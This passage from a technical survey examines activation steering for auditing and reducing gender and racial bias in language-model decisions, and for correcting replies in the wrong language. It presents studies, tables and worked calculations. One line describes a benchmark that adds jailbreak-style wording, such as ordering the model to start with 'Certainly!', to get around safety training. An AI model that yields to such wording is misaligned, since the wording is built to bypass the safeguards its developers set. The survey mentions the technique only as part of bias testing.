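where s is the model's probability for female words minus its probability for male words. ρ₉₀ and s₉₀ are the 90th percentiles of the projection and of s among texts that the model considers female, and ρ₁₀ and s₁₀ are the 10th percentiles among texts that it considers male. If the projections run from −6 to 6 and the scores from −0.8 to 0.8, k is 12/1.6 = 7.5, so the sweep goes slightly beyond the range of these texts. But if the scores run only from −0.3 to 0.3, k is 20 and the sweep is more than three times as long as that range. The weaker a model's answers about the concept, the further the audit pushes.

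### Four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues applied the audit to four tasks:

- In the judicial task, the only evidence is something the defendant said, in African American English or Standard American English, as in the invented trials of Hofmann and colleagues. The outcomes are the rates of conviction and of death sentences.
- In the credit task, the model rates 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad risks from 20 facts about each.
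- The admissions task comes from Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. The model sees an applicant's first name, grades, activities and recommendation letters, and accepts or rejects them.
- The medical task consists of board exam questions about patients of different genders and ethnicities, and the outcome is accuracy.

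The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, plus specialised models for law (Saul-7B), finance (Fin-Llama3) and medicine (Med-Llama3). The researchers derived the gender direction from ChatGPT's sentences about gendered traits, which they had used before. For race, they used tweets and AI instructions in African American English and their Standard American English versions.

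On credit, Llama called women bad risks 0.69 percentage points less often than men in the word-swap test, while the slope under steering was −5.11. On convictions, the dialect of the defendant's words changed Saul-7B's results by less than 3 points, while the slope along the race direction was 19.66. Most models showed little bias on admissions and medicine under either method, which suggests that steering doesn't show large effects on every task.

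### Comparing a slope with a gap

The two numbers in each pair have different units because the word-swap result is a gap between two groups and the slope is a change per unit of λ. The sweep from −1 to +1 covers two units, so Llama's slope corresponds to a difference of about 10 points from one end of the sweep to the other.

Comparing the two tests requires knowing how far apart "Gender: female" and "Gender: male" lie along the direction. If they were 0.135 units apart, the slope would predict a gap of 5.11 × 0.135 = 0.69 points, the same as the word swap found. The two tests would then agree, and the steering figure would be larger only because steering moved the hidden state further along the direction than swapping the words does.

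The slope could still indicate bias that appears only with stronger cues. Cyberey and colleagues tested this by replacing the stated gender in the credit applications with first names. They grouped the names by what share of the American babies given each name were girls. The names' projections onto the gender direction correlated with this share at 0.70 to 0.82. The table gives the gender gap in "bad credit" predictions for stated gender and for the names most skewed toward one gender, along with the slopes for two gender directions. The second direction comes from texts in which people wrote as themselves or posed as someone of another race.

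| Model | Stated gender | Most one-sided names | Slope, first direction | Slope, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 or −1.30 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

(The paper gives two of Qwen's figures one way round in one place and the other way round in another.)

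The result for Fin-Llama3 is the best evidence for the method. Stating the applicant's gender suggested a bias against women. Steering suggested the opposite, and so did swapping the applicant's name. The steering slope had correctly indicated the direction of an effect that the first word-swap test missed. An auditor could use steering to decide which concepts deserve a wider search for real inputs that change the decision.

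The names are weaker evidence about the size of the bias. Llama's gap dropped from 4.26 to 1.26 points when the researchers included slightly less one-sided names, so the close match with steering depends on using only the most one-sided names. Qwen doesn't fit the pattern, since the most one-sided names affected it less than stated gender did. Names can also suggest age, class and ethnicity. The test covered only gender in the credit task.

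The gender direction comes from sentences about stereotyped traits, so pushing the model towards "female" may also push it towards "careful" or "reliable", traits that a lender could reasonably consider. Fitting the direction to contrast pairs instead would reduce this problem.

### Hidden states that no prompt produces

Steering may also create hidden states that the model never has in normal use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, there is almost surely no prompt that produces exactly the same hidden state as steering. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed list, so they produce only isolated points in the activation space, and a shifted point will almost never land on another one. The same would be true of a tiny, harmless shift, and the paper leaves open how close steered states come to real ones.

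Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common intervention methods, including one that adds a mean difference, produced hidden states measurably different from natural ones. They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates computations that normal inputs don't use. In a pernicious case, a loan decision could change because of computations that no application would trigger. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering a model in a straight line from one day of the week to another produced intermediate outputs far from those of normal runs. Steering along a curved path through the natural hidden states avoided this.

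Steered states can lie close to natural ones and still work through the wrong mechanism, so checking their distance isn't enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added extra pathways to four models. They planted these pathways to be inactive on all the test prompts, and so knew which interventions worked only through them. One task was choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". Two common distance measures identified the wrong-mechanism cases with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because these cases tended to lie closer to natural states than the others.

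Liu and Chen propose testing the later layers instead. They keep each neuron in those layers within the range it takes in normal runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In a grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30%, but only when the researchers barred the intervention from using the model's usual direction. The method can miss unnatural combinations of individually normal values, so we can't tell from these figures how common the problem is. An auditor could still run the same check on a steered credit decision.

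Cyberey and colleagues looked for side effects in another way. For each fact x in a credit application, they estimated the share of the variation in the output y that it explains:

S(x) = Var( E[y | x] ) / Var(y)

Statisticians call this a first-order Sobol' index. Credit history had an index of 0.33 in Llama, and steering changed the indices of the five most important facts by at most 0.01 in every model. Stating gender changed them by up to 0.02, and adding names by up to 0.07. Steering therefore didn't disrupt the models' use of the financial facts. However, these indices would also stay the same if steering raised everyone's "bad credit" probability by the same amount, whether or not gender was the cause.

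Pushing the same distance along random directions would test for such a general shift, but the paper doesn't report this control. The small slopes on admissions and medicine are some evidence against a general shift, although those decisions may just be harder to move.

### Much larger pushes

The size of the push also matters when interpreting the results of *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). The study gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The approval rates differed by 0.13 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripathy and Buckmann then took 32 approved applications with White names and steered the model's hidden states towards the average for Black names. Steering at some middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials.

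This required a push of up to 40 times the average difference between the two groups. That difference was about 1% of the length of a hidden state, so the largest push was about 40% of that length, far larger than the effect of a typical name change. The experiment shows that someone with access to the hidden states could make the model discriminate, but not that real applicants face discrimination.

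Steering in the opposite direction had much less effect, and Qwen2.5 showed the reverse pattern. A single slope would hide such one-sided responses, so an audit should also show the output at each value of λ.

Tripathy and Buckmann included placebo vectors, built from differences between names from the same racial group. These flipped far fewer decisions. But they were much shorter than the race vector, and the researchers multiplied them by the same factors, so they shifted the hidden states less. A fairer placebo would have the same length as the race vector.

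### Two race directions for the same model

A second reply from Cyberey and colleagues is that directions from different datasets give similar results, while word-swap tests can contradict each other. For the judicial task, they compared the dialect-based race direction with one from the same texts as the second gender direction. They also ran a second word-swap test that stated the defendant's race. The table shows the effects on convictions, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants:

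| Model | Dialect swapped | Race stated | Slope, dialect direction | Slope, identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

In the first three models, the two slopes are close. But we would expect some agreement because their directions are also similar, with cosines of 0.68 to 0.84. The two directions might also share a flaw, such as representing informal writing as well as race.

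For Saul-7B, one slope was more than four times the other. The researchers think this is because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. If an auditor set the threshold at 5 points, Saul-7B would fail with the first direction and pass with the second. Ministral's gender slopes on credit also differed by a factor of 2.5, even though the cosine between the directions was 0.89. The sign of a slope therefore seems more reliable than its size.

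It is hard to tell from these results even whether the models are biased for or against Black defendants. Stating that a defendant was Black reduced convictions in all four models, whereas steering towards "Black" increased them. Cyberey and colleagues point out that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in the dataset's label, which could make dialect a poor substitute for race. This doesn't explain the results when the prompt states the defendant's race. Perhaps stating it makes the models avoid decisions that look prejudiced, and steering bypasses this effect. If so, switching the dialect to African American English should also have increased convictions, but it slightly reduced them in three of the four models, so only the steering results are evidence that those three are biased against Black defendants.

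A model can also be biased when the slope is small. In the admissions task, stating race along with a matching name gave Black applicants an advantage of 3.18 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but the slopes were only 0.88 and 0.14, possibly because a direction from dialect or personal writing doesn't represent race well in a list of qualifications. Nguyen and Tan found similar limits with a set of race directions fitted to the admissions task itself. Interventions with these directions also worked in a hiring task, but could fail when the researchers changed the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race. Before trusting a low slope, an auditor should check that steering changes the model's answer when the same prompt asks for the applicant's race.

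### Access to the model

To run this audit, an auditor must be able to read and overwrite the model's hidden states and collect its outputs. Having the probabilities of the possible answers makes the measurement more precise. The audit doesn't require training data, and it doesn't require gradients because it estimates the slope from repeated runs. Open models provide the necessary access, but ordinary customers of a closed model don't have it, so the developer would have to run the audit or let an outside auditor do it.

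Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need this kind of access for thorough scrutiny and should disclose what access they had. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access to outputs as the minimum for any audit, because output tests show how the system would behave in practice. A steering audit can't replace output tests for this purpose, because it changes hidden states directly, which applicants can't do.

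Output tests also have weaknesses. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model saw the same application under four names, it always ranked the four equally. The models usually recognised the request as a fairness test. But applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood also tied, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

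Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by varying the applicants' qualifications and balancing them across groups. The models' open-ended answers described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests. Across all formats, none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests, although the study couldn't rule out small effects in every domain. Listing candidates first raised them by an average of 0.11 places in the ranking.

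## Reducing gender bias with the same direction

A steering audit moves hidden states along the gender direction to see whether a decision changes. A repair edits hidden states in a similar way to stop gender from affecting the output. Some repairs remove or reset each hidden state's projection onto the gender direction. Others add a separate vector that points towards unstereotyped answers. If these repairs use a probe, they use it only to choose when to add the vector.

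### Removing the projection

Ablation subtracts the part of a hidden state that lies along the gender direction v, which has length one:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8), and the state for a nurse was (5, 10). Its projection onto v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has a projection of 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. Doing the same for every other hidden state also reduces its projection to zero, so a probe along v can no longer distinguish a nurse from an electrician. Bouchouchi and colleagues used this method to remove most of the gender polarisation from Llama's texts about professions.

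Cyberey and colleagues use an adjustable version, and apply it at only one layer:

h′ = h + λ (h · v) v

Setting λ to −1 removes the projection entirely (ablation), and −0.5 halves it. The size and sign of the correction depend on the projection, so a strongly female sentence is shifted far towards male and a neutral sentence barely changes. Adding the same vector to every sentence would correct some too much and others too little, and a developer usually can't know in advance which way a user's prompt will lean.

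They tested this on the prompts that ask which gender a sentence mentions. The bias score is the root mean square of s(x), the probability of female words minus that of male words. It is 0 if the model always gives the two equal probability, and 1 if it puts all the probability on one gender for every prompt. The table shows the score before and after steering with λ = −1, using either the difference in means or the weighted mean difference. The last column is the correlation between s(x) and the projection onto the weighted direction.

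| Model | Before | Difference in means | Weighted mean difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
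| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The score fell in every model, but it doesn't measure bias alone, because a correct answer of "female" about a woman also adds to it. A model with a score of zero couldn't identify anyone's gender, even when it was explicit. The results therefore show that steering removes gender information from the answer, but not whether it removes stereotypes while keeping facts. The main experiments also don't test general ability.

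The method needed an adjustment for the pronoun task with Qwen-1.8B, where most projections had shifted to the female side. The correction therefore either pushed prompts where the model favoured "he" further towards male or had too little effect. Raising the strength to λ = −1.5 didn't help. The researchers then measured projections from m, the average hidden state of a third of the new prompts, using (h − m) · v in place of h · v. With this offset, λ = −1.5 brought more of the pronoun scores close to zero. At λ = −2, which reflects each projection to the other side of the new centre, the model's preferences reversed. This reversal is good evidence that the direction affects the choice of pronoun, but the offset means that a developer needs sample prompts from each task to find the neutral point.

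### Moving hidden states to a neutral point

Ablation sets the projection to zero, and zero may be far from neutral. Suppose the electrician's hidden state in the earlier example is (7, 6), which has a projection of 9. If the nurse's 11 is typical of women and the electrician's 9 is typical of men, the neutral value is 10. Ablation moves the two states by 11 and 9 units to remove a difference of only 2. Affine editing moves each projection to the neutral value b instead:

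h′ = h − (h · v − b) v

The nurse moves to (4.4, 9.2) and the electrician to (7.6, 6.8). Both now have a projection of 10, and each has moved by only one unit. Affine editing removes the same difference as ablation but changes the hidden states much less.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this method to hiring. They asked models whether to interview the candidates described in real IT résumés, varying only the names and pronouns. They fitted directions for gender and race on a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios, set b halfway between the two groups' average projections, and edited the hidden state of every token at every layer.

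All the prompts contained an instruction against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, the four open models (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B) had racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points. Adding a description of the employer, such as text from Meta's careers page, produced much larger gaps. In Mistral, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. The models also favoured women over men, generally by a smaller margin. Affine editing reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point.

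The edit also worked when the résumé had no name and the only clue to race was a college, such as Howard University, which is historically Black, or Georgetown University, where most students are white. This is a harder test than new names because the training scenarios signalled race differently. The result suggests that the direction represents something more general than a list of names.

The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Plain ablation worked in Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this may be because Gemma-3's hidden states are unusually long. That would fit the example above, since long hidden states can have a neutral value far from zero.

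The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't explain all of Gemma-3 12B's increase. Closing a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more of the less favoured group raises the average by only 6 points. Closing two such gaps, for race and for gender, would add at most about 12 points, which is less than the 13.5-point increase. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, which would matter to an employer even if the model treated both groups alike.

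### Steering towards unstereotyped answers

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, add a fixed vector w to the hidden state, whatever its projection:

h′ = h + λ w

They built their vector from pairs of more and less stereotyped answers, so it doesn't run from male to female. Both answers in a pair were to the same question from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. They subtracted the hidden states within each of 300 pairs and took the first principal component, the direction along which these differences are largest. They did this separately for gender and seven other categories, such as age and race.

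One BBQ question says that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. In half the questions the text does settle the matter, and the model should then give the answer it supports, whether or not this fits the stereotype. The researchers tested the vectors on other BBQ questions and on three further benchmarks:

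- CLEAR-Bias asks for a choice or a sentence completion and often adds wording designed to get around a model's safety training, such as an order to begin with "Certainly!". The score is the percentage of answers that aren't stereotyped.
- StereoSet gives a context and compares the probabilities of a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. A model scores 100 if it prefers sensible continuations but shows no preference for stereotypes, and 0 if it always prefers the stereotype.
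- MMLU measures what the repair costs in general knowledge.

All the tests used Mistral 7B Instruct. The researchers compared steering with three alternatives. One was an instruction to give fair answers without stereotypes. Another was Self-Debias, in which the model writes several answers and checks each one for bias. The third was LoRA fine-tuning on the BBQ questions used to build the vectors. The table shows the gender results, along with one overall MMLU score for each method:

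| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 61.9 | 58.2 | 50.7 |
| Prompting | 56.3 | 76.7 | 54.8 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.2 | 63.3 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.5 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 67.0 | 77.6 | 62.5 | 46.8 |

Steering did best on two of the three bias benchmarks and lowered the MMLU score least. However, the comparison with fine-tuning is weak. The fine-tuned model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. The training had evidently damaged the model, and a better training method might have done much less harm. Bouchouchi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their models to show less gender bias with little effect on general test scores.

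Steering may also have made the model ignore evidence. Half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information to choose an answer, so a model that always replied "not enough information" would be right 50% of the time. Steering raised accuracy to 67%, so the model isn't just doing this. But if it got 95% of the questions without enough information right, it would be right on only 39% of the others. Siddique and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two halves, so it's unclear whether steering had this effect.

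### Why the gains shrink on other benchmarks

Averaged over all the categories tested, steering improved the scores by 12.8 percentage points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and 1 on StereoSet. The gain was largest on BBQ partly because the researchers used that benchmark to fit the vectors, choose the layers and choose the strength λ. The resulting average vector and strength will suit BBQ better than a benchmark with different questions.

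The answer format probably matters too. The pairs used to build the vectors differ only in the answer letter, so the vectors may partly represent the choice of a particular kind of option, such as "can't answer". This would help on CLEAR-Bias, which includes multiple-choice questions, but do little on StereoSet, where the model doesn't choose an option and the score depends on the probabilities of whole sentences.

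The averages combine categories with different results. For gender, the gain was slightly larger on CLEAR-Bias (15.7 points) than on BBQ (14.0), although prompting did almost as well on CLEAR-Bias. On StereoSet, the score rose 4.3 points for gender and 3.0 for race but fell 4.1 for religion. Fine-tuning on the same BBQ questions raised the StereoSet gender score by 14.4 points, so at least one method can transfer despite the difference between the benchmarks.

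### Steering only when a probe detects bias

A fixed vector changes every answer, including those that were already fair. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, add a vector only if a logistic-regression probe classifies the hidden state as biased:

h′ = h + d if σ(w · h + b) < 0.5, and h′ = h otherwise

The probe outputs the probability that the answer will be unbiased. The vector d is the average hidden state for unbiased answers minus the average for biased answers, computed from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts. The paper's formula reverses this subtraction, but its description makes the intended direction clear. The method therefore estimates separate directions for detecting and correcting bias.

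The researchers tested six chat and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also removed the probe to see what the vector would do if it applied to every prompt. These are the accuracies on BBQ for four of the models:

| Model | No steering | Always steering | Steering when the probe detects bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 |
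| Llama-3-8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 |

(For the two Vicuna models, the paper gives identical zero-shot figures for constant steering, probably by mistake.)

Steering all the time made Llama-3 and Mistral less accurate, although it reduced their bias scores. For questions without enough information, the bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

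where the stereotyped share is the proportion of stereotyped answers among those that name one of the two people. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its definite answers are stereotyped, its score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. In Llama-3, the score fell from 13.6% to 0.7% with constant steering and to 1.5% with the probe. The probe therefore gave up a little of the bias reduction for a gain of 28 points in accuracy.

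The gains on BBQ are probably inflated. The researchers trained the probe on four fifths of a dataset that included all of BBQ, then tested the full method on BBQ, so most of the test questions were in the probe's training data. The probe may also be less accurate on unfamiliar topics. Probes trained on one BBQ category correctly classified more than 90% of held-out examples from that category, but fewer than 80% of those from other categories.

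The results on other benchmarks are therefore more informative. UNQOVER consists of questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and accuracy on it rose by 8 to 37 points. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to a more stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. There, the preference for stereotypes fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points from about 70%. Like the vectors of Siddique and colleagues, this vector works much better on multiple-choice questions than on sentence probabilities.

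The vector also doesn't seem to be specific to gender. Li and colleagues computed a separate vector for each category, and the cosine similarities between them were above 0.90. They conclude that the model represents fairness in much the same way for all social groups. But the pairs contrast a neutral answer, such as "not enough information", with a stereotyped one, so a general tendency to choose the neutral option would also make the vectors similar.

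General ability hardly changed. Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.2 on two other sets of questions. The MMLU drop was small partly because the probe's training data included MMLU questions, all labelled as unbiased, so the probe learned not to trigger steering on them. The other two sets weren't in its training data, so they are better evidence that the probe doesn't trigger steering on ordinary questions.

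Li and colleagues also compared their method with a prompting technique that finds patterns in a model's biased answers and warns against them. On Llama-3, prompting reached 99.8% accuracy on UNQOVER, compared with 58.0% for steering. On BBQ, however, it reduced accuracy from 71.0% to 55.5%, probably because the prompt made the model less likely to name anyone, even when the text gave the answer.

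A switch like this can also control a fine-tuned adapter. *Acmite* (2026) trains a small adapter to reduce gender bias and turns it on only when the input is similar enough to stored stereotype-related texts. It measures similarity as the cosine between text embeddings, so it doesn't need a probe of the model's hidden states.

### Whether the best detector is the best lever

Using a probe's direction to reduce gender bias assumes that the direction that best predicts gender is also the most effective one for changing the model's output. But if the direction only correlates with the information the model uses, shifting the hidden states along it may have little effect.

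In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured detection and steering separately for 500 concepts on instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For detection, they calculated the AUC on labelled texts. For steering, they tried to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. They took the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an unreadable answer scores 0 even if it is full of the concept.

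| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. Choosing the autoencoder feature with the best AUC greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. A direction's detection score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will steer. However, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks at once, detected concepts about as well as the difference in means and the linear probe and steered much better than either. A single direction can therefore detect and steer reasonably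 well if researchers optimise it for both.

The geometry of the hidden states explains part of the gap. In the earlier two-axis example, where the female average is 2 units from the male one on each axis, the best detector relies mostly on the less noisy first axis. A push of 2.83 units along the difference in means moves the average male state by (2, 2), exactly to the female average. A push of the same length along the detector's direction moves it by about (2.81, 0.31), which is too far on the first axis and not nearly far enough on the second. If the later layers use the second axis to choose a pronoun, this push will have little effect on the pronoun, even though a probe's output would change a lot.

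Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between these two extremes. With Δ as the difference in means, Σ as the covariance within each group and I as the identity matrix, they used

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

The larger λ is, the less the covariance affects the direction. A small λ gives a direction close to the best detector, and a very large one gives the difference in means. The steering strength is a separate setting. Stronger steering has larger effects whatever the direction, so the researchers adjusted the strength for each direction until all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

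They tried this at ten layers in three instruction-tuned models, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of texts for both tasks. The affine edit of Karvonen and Marks also uses an intermediate direction. They divide each number in the difference in means by its standard deviation, whereas the best detector, ignoring correlations between dimensions, would divide by the variance. They chose the standard deviation because it reduced the damage to Gemma-3's MMLU scores.

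A direction's effect also depends on the prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that for a small push, the change in the probability of a concept's words is approximately the product of three factors:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's scores for possible next words. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and the concept's words, and it can be negative. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words before the push. If female words have a total probability of 50%, responsiveness is 0.5. If they have a probability of 1%, for example where the sentence doesn't need a pronoun next, it is only about 0.1, so the same push would have a fifth of the effect even if the direction were equally good in both places.

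Across 50 concepts and four models, directions from the difference in means had 26% more capacity than linear probes. The later layers responded mainly to about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions, and these dimensions varied between contexts. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. A tester who wants one direction for both detection and steering may therefore lose very little detection accuracy.

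The gap between detecting a concept and controlling it is much wider for some concepts. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated real from invented content with an AUC of 1.000, but the direction that changed the model's behaviour had an AUC of about 0.7. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) reports a different problem with steering Gemma-3-4B-it to counter gender stereotypes. Given "Boys are careless", the steered model wrote that "people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", which removes the reference to boys but keeps the insult.

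The best evidence on gender comes from Cyberey and colleagues, and it is mixed. The weighted mean difference tracked the models' answers at least as well as the difference in means did, and steering with it left less bias in six of the eight models. But Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B both had a correlation of 0.98, and steering reduced the bias score from 0.65 to 0.32 in one and to 0.02 in the other. Across the eight models, the correlation was only a moderate predictor of the size of the reduction, with a coefficient of about 0.5. Developers therefore have to measure the reduction directly, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee it.

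The strong detection results in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (Dubey, 2025) could easily be mistaken for evidence that steering reduces bias. A probe on GPT-2 Large separated 140 biased and neutral sentences with an AUC of 1.0, but the only evidence for steering is three sample completions. In one, the steered model still wrote that women "should always allow the men to start".

### Steering compared with prompting

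In AXBENCH, prompting steered models far better than any method that changes hidden states, and full or partial fine-tuning, with scores of 0.62 to 0.74, also beat all of those methods. In the hiring study, instructions against discrimination failed and affine editing worked, but the two tests require opposite things from the model. A model prompted to mention a bridge only has to add it to the answer, which is easy, while a model told to ignore gender must leave out an influence that may not appear in its reasoning at all. Karvonen and Marks examined written explanations from commercial models whose interview decisions were biased and found none that mentioned race or gender.

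The studies of bias benchmarks don't show a consistent winner either. Steering beat the fairness instruction in all three of Siddique and colleagues' gender tests, but by less than a point on CLEAR-Bias. They tried only one instruction, and a better one might have beaten steering there. A developer with access to the hidden states can also use both methods. In the hiring study, the prompts already contained an instruction against discrimination when the researchers applied the affine edit, so the edit's benefit was in addition to any from the instruction.

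## Correcting language preference with language directions

A model can fail users of languages other than English in two ways that need different repairs. It may answer in the wrong language, for example by replying in French to a French question that asks for an answer in German. Or it may use the right language but give an answer that fits an English-speaking country. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and GPT-4o answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. Language directions work fairly well against wrong-language answers, but they do much less to correct answers that assume an English-speaking country.

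### Language confusion

Language confusion occurs when a model replies in the wrong language or switches language partway through. The Language Confusion Benchmark measures this by splitting replies into lines and running a language-identification program on each line. The pass rate is the percentage of lines in the expected language.

In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reduce language confusion by steering. They run the parallel sentences of FLORES-200 through the model and, at each layer, average the hidden states over all tokens of the sentences in a language l, excluding each sentence's first token. They then subtract the average over all languages, which removes the content that the translations share and leaves a language vector r(l). Schröder, Schulz and Hammer compute directions for several groups in the same way.

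If the reply should be in the language of the prompt, the method scales this vector to length one, multiplies it by a strength α and adds it to the hidden states at every layer. If the user wants a different language, it also steers away from the language of the prompt:

h′ = h + α (r(target) − r(source)) / ‖r(target) − r(source)‖

The added term is the ordinary difference in means between the two languages, scaled to length α.

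A second version, ReCoVeR+, adds a small module that computes a further correction from the hidden state and both language vectors. The module was trained on 4,400 requests and replies, which GPT-4o translated to cover 18 languages.

The table shows the results when users ask for a reply in another language. The English prompts come from the Language Confusion Benchmark, and the others come from MultiQ, a set of questions that the researchers posed in German, Swahili, Turkish and four other languages. An answer counts as correct only if it is also in the requested language.

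| Model | Pass rate, English prompts | Pass rate, other prompts | Correct answers, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 | 33.1 | 16.6 |
| with ReCoVeR | 97.9 | 93.7 | 25.4 |
| with ReCoVeR+ | 97.0 | 91.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 | 58.0 | 27.8 |
| with ReCoVeR | 95.2 | 88.1 | 32.1 |
| with ReCoVeR+ | 97.0 | 90.9 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 | 35.7 | 17.9 |
| with ReCoVeR | 94.5 | 76.1 | 27.4 |
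| with ReCoVeR+ | 96.6 | 83.0 | 29.4 |

The gains are largest for non-English prompts, where the models tend to stay in the language of the question, which isn't a preference for English. Gemma shows a clearer preference for English when it sometimes answers in English even though the whole conversation should be in another language. Its pass rate on that test was 88.4%, and plain ReCoVeR left it at 87.8%. Correcting the problem required the trained module in ReCoVeR+, which raised the pass rate to 98.1%.

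*TLPO* (2026) lists several alternatives to steering, including fine-tuning on pairs of good and mixed-language replies, and a gate that suppresses tokens from the wrong language during generation.

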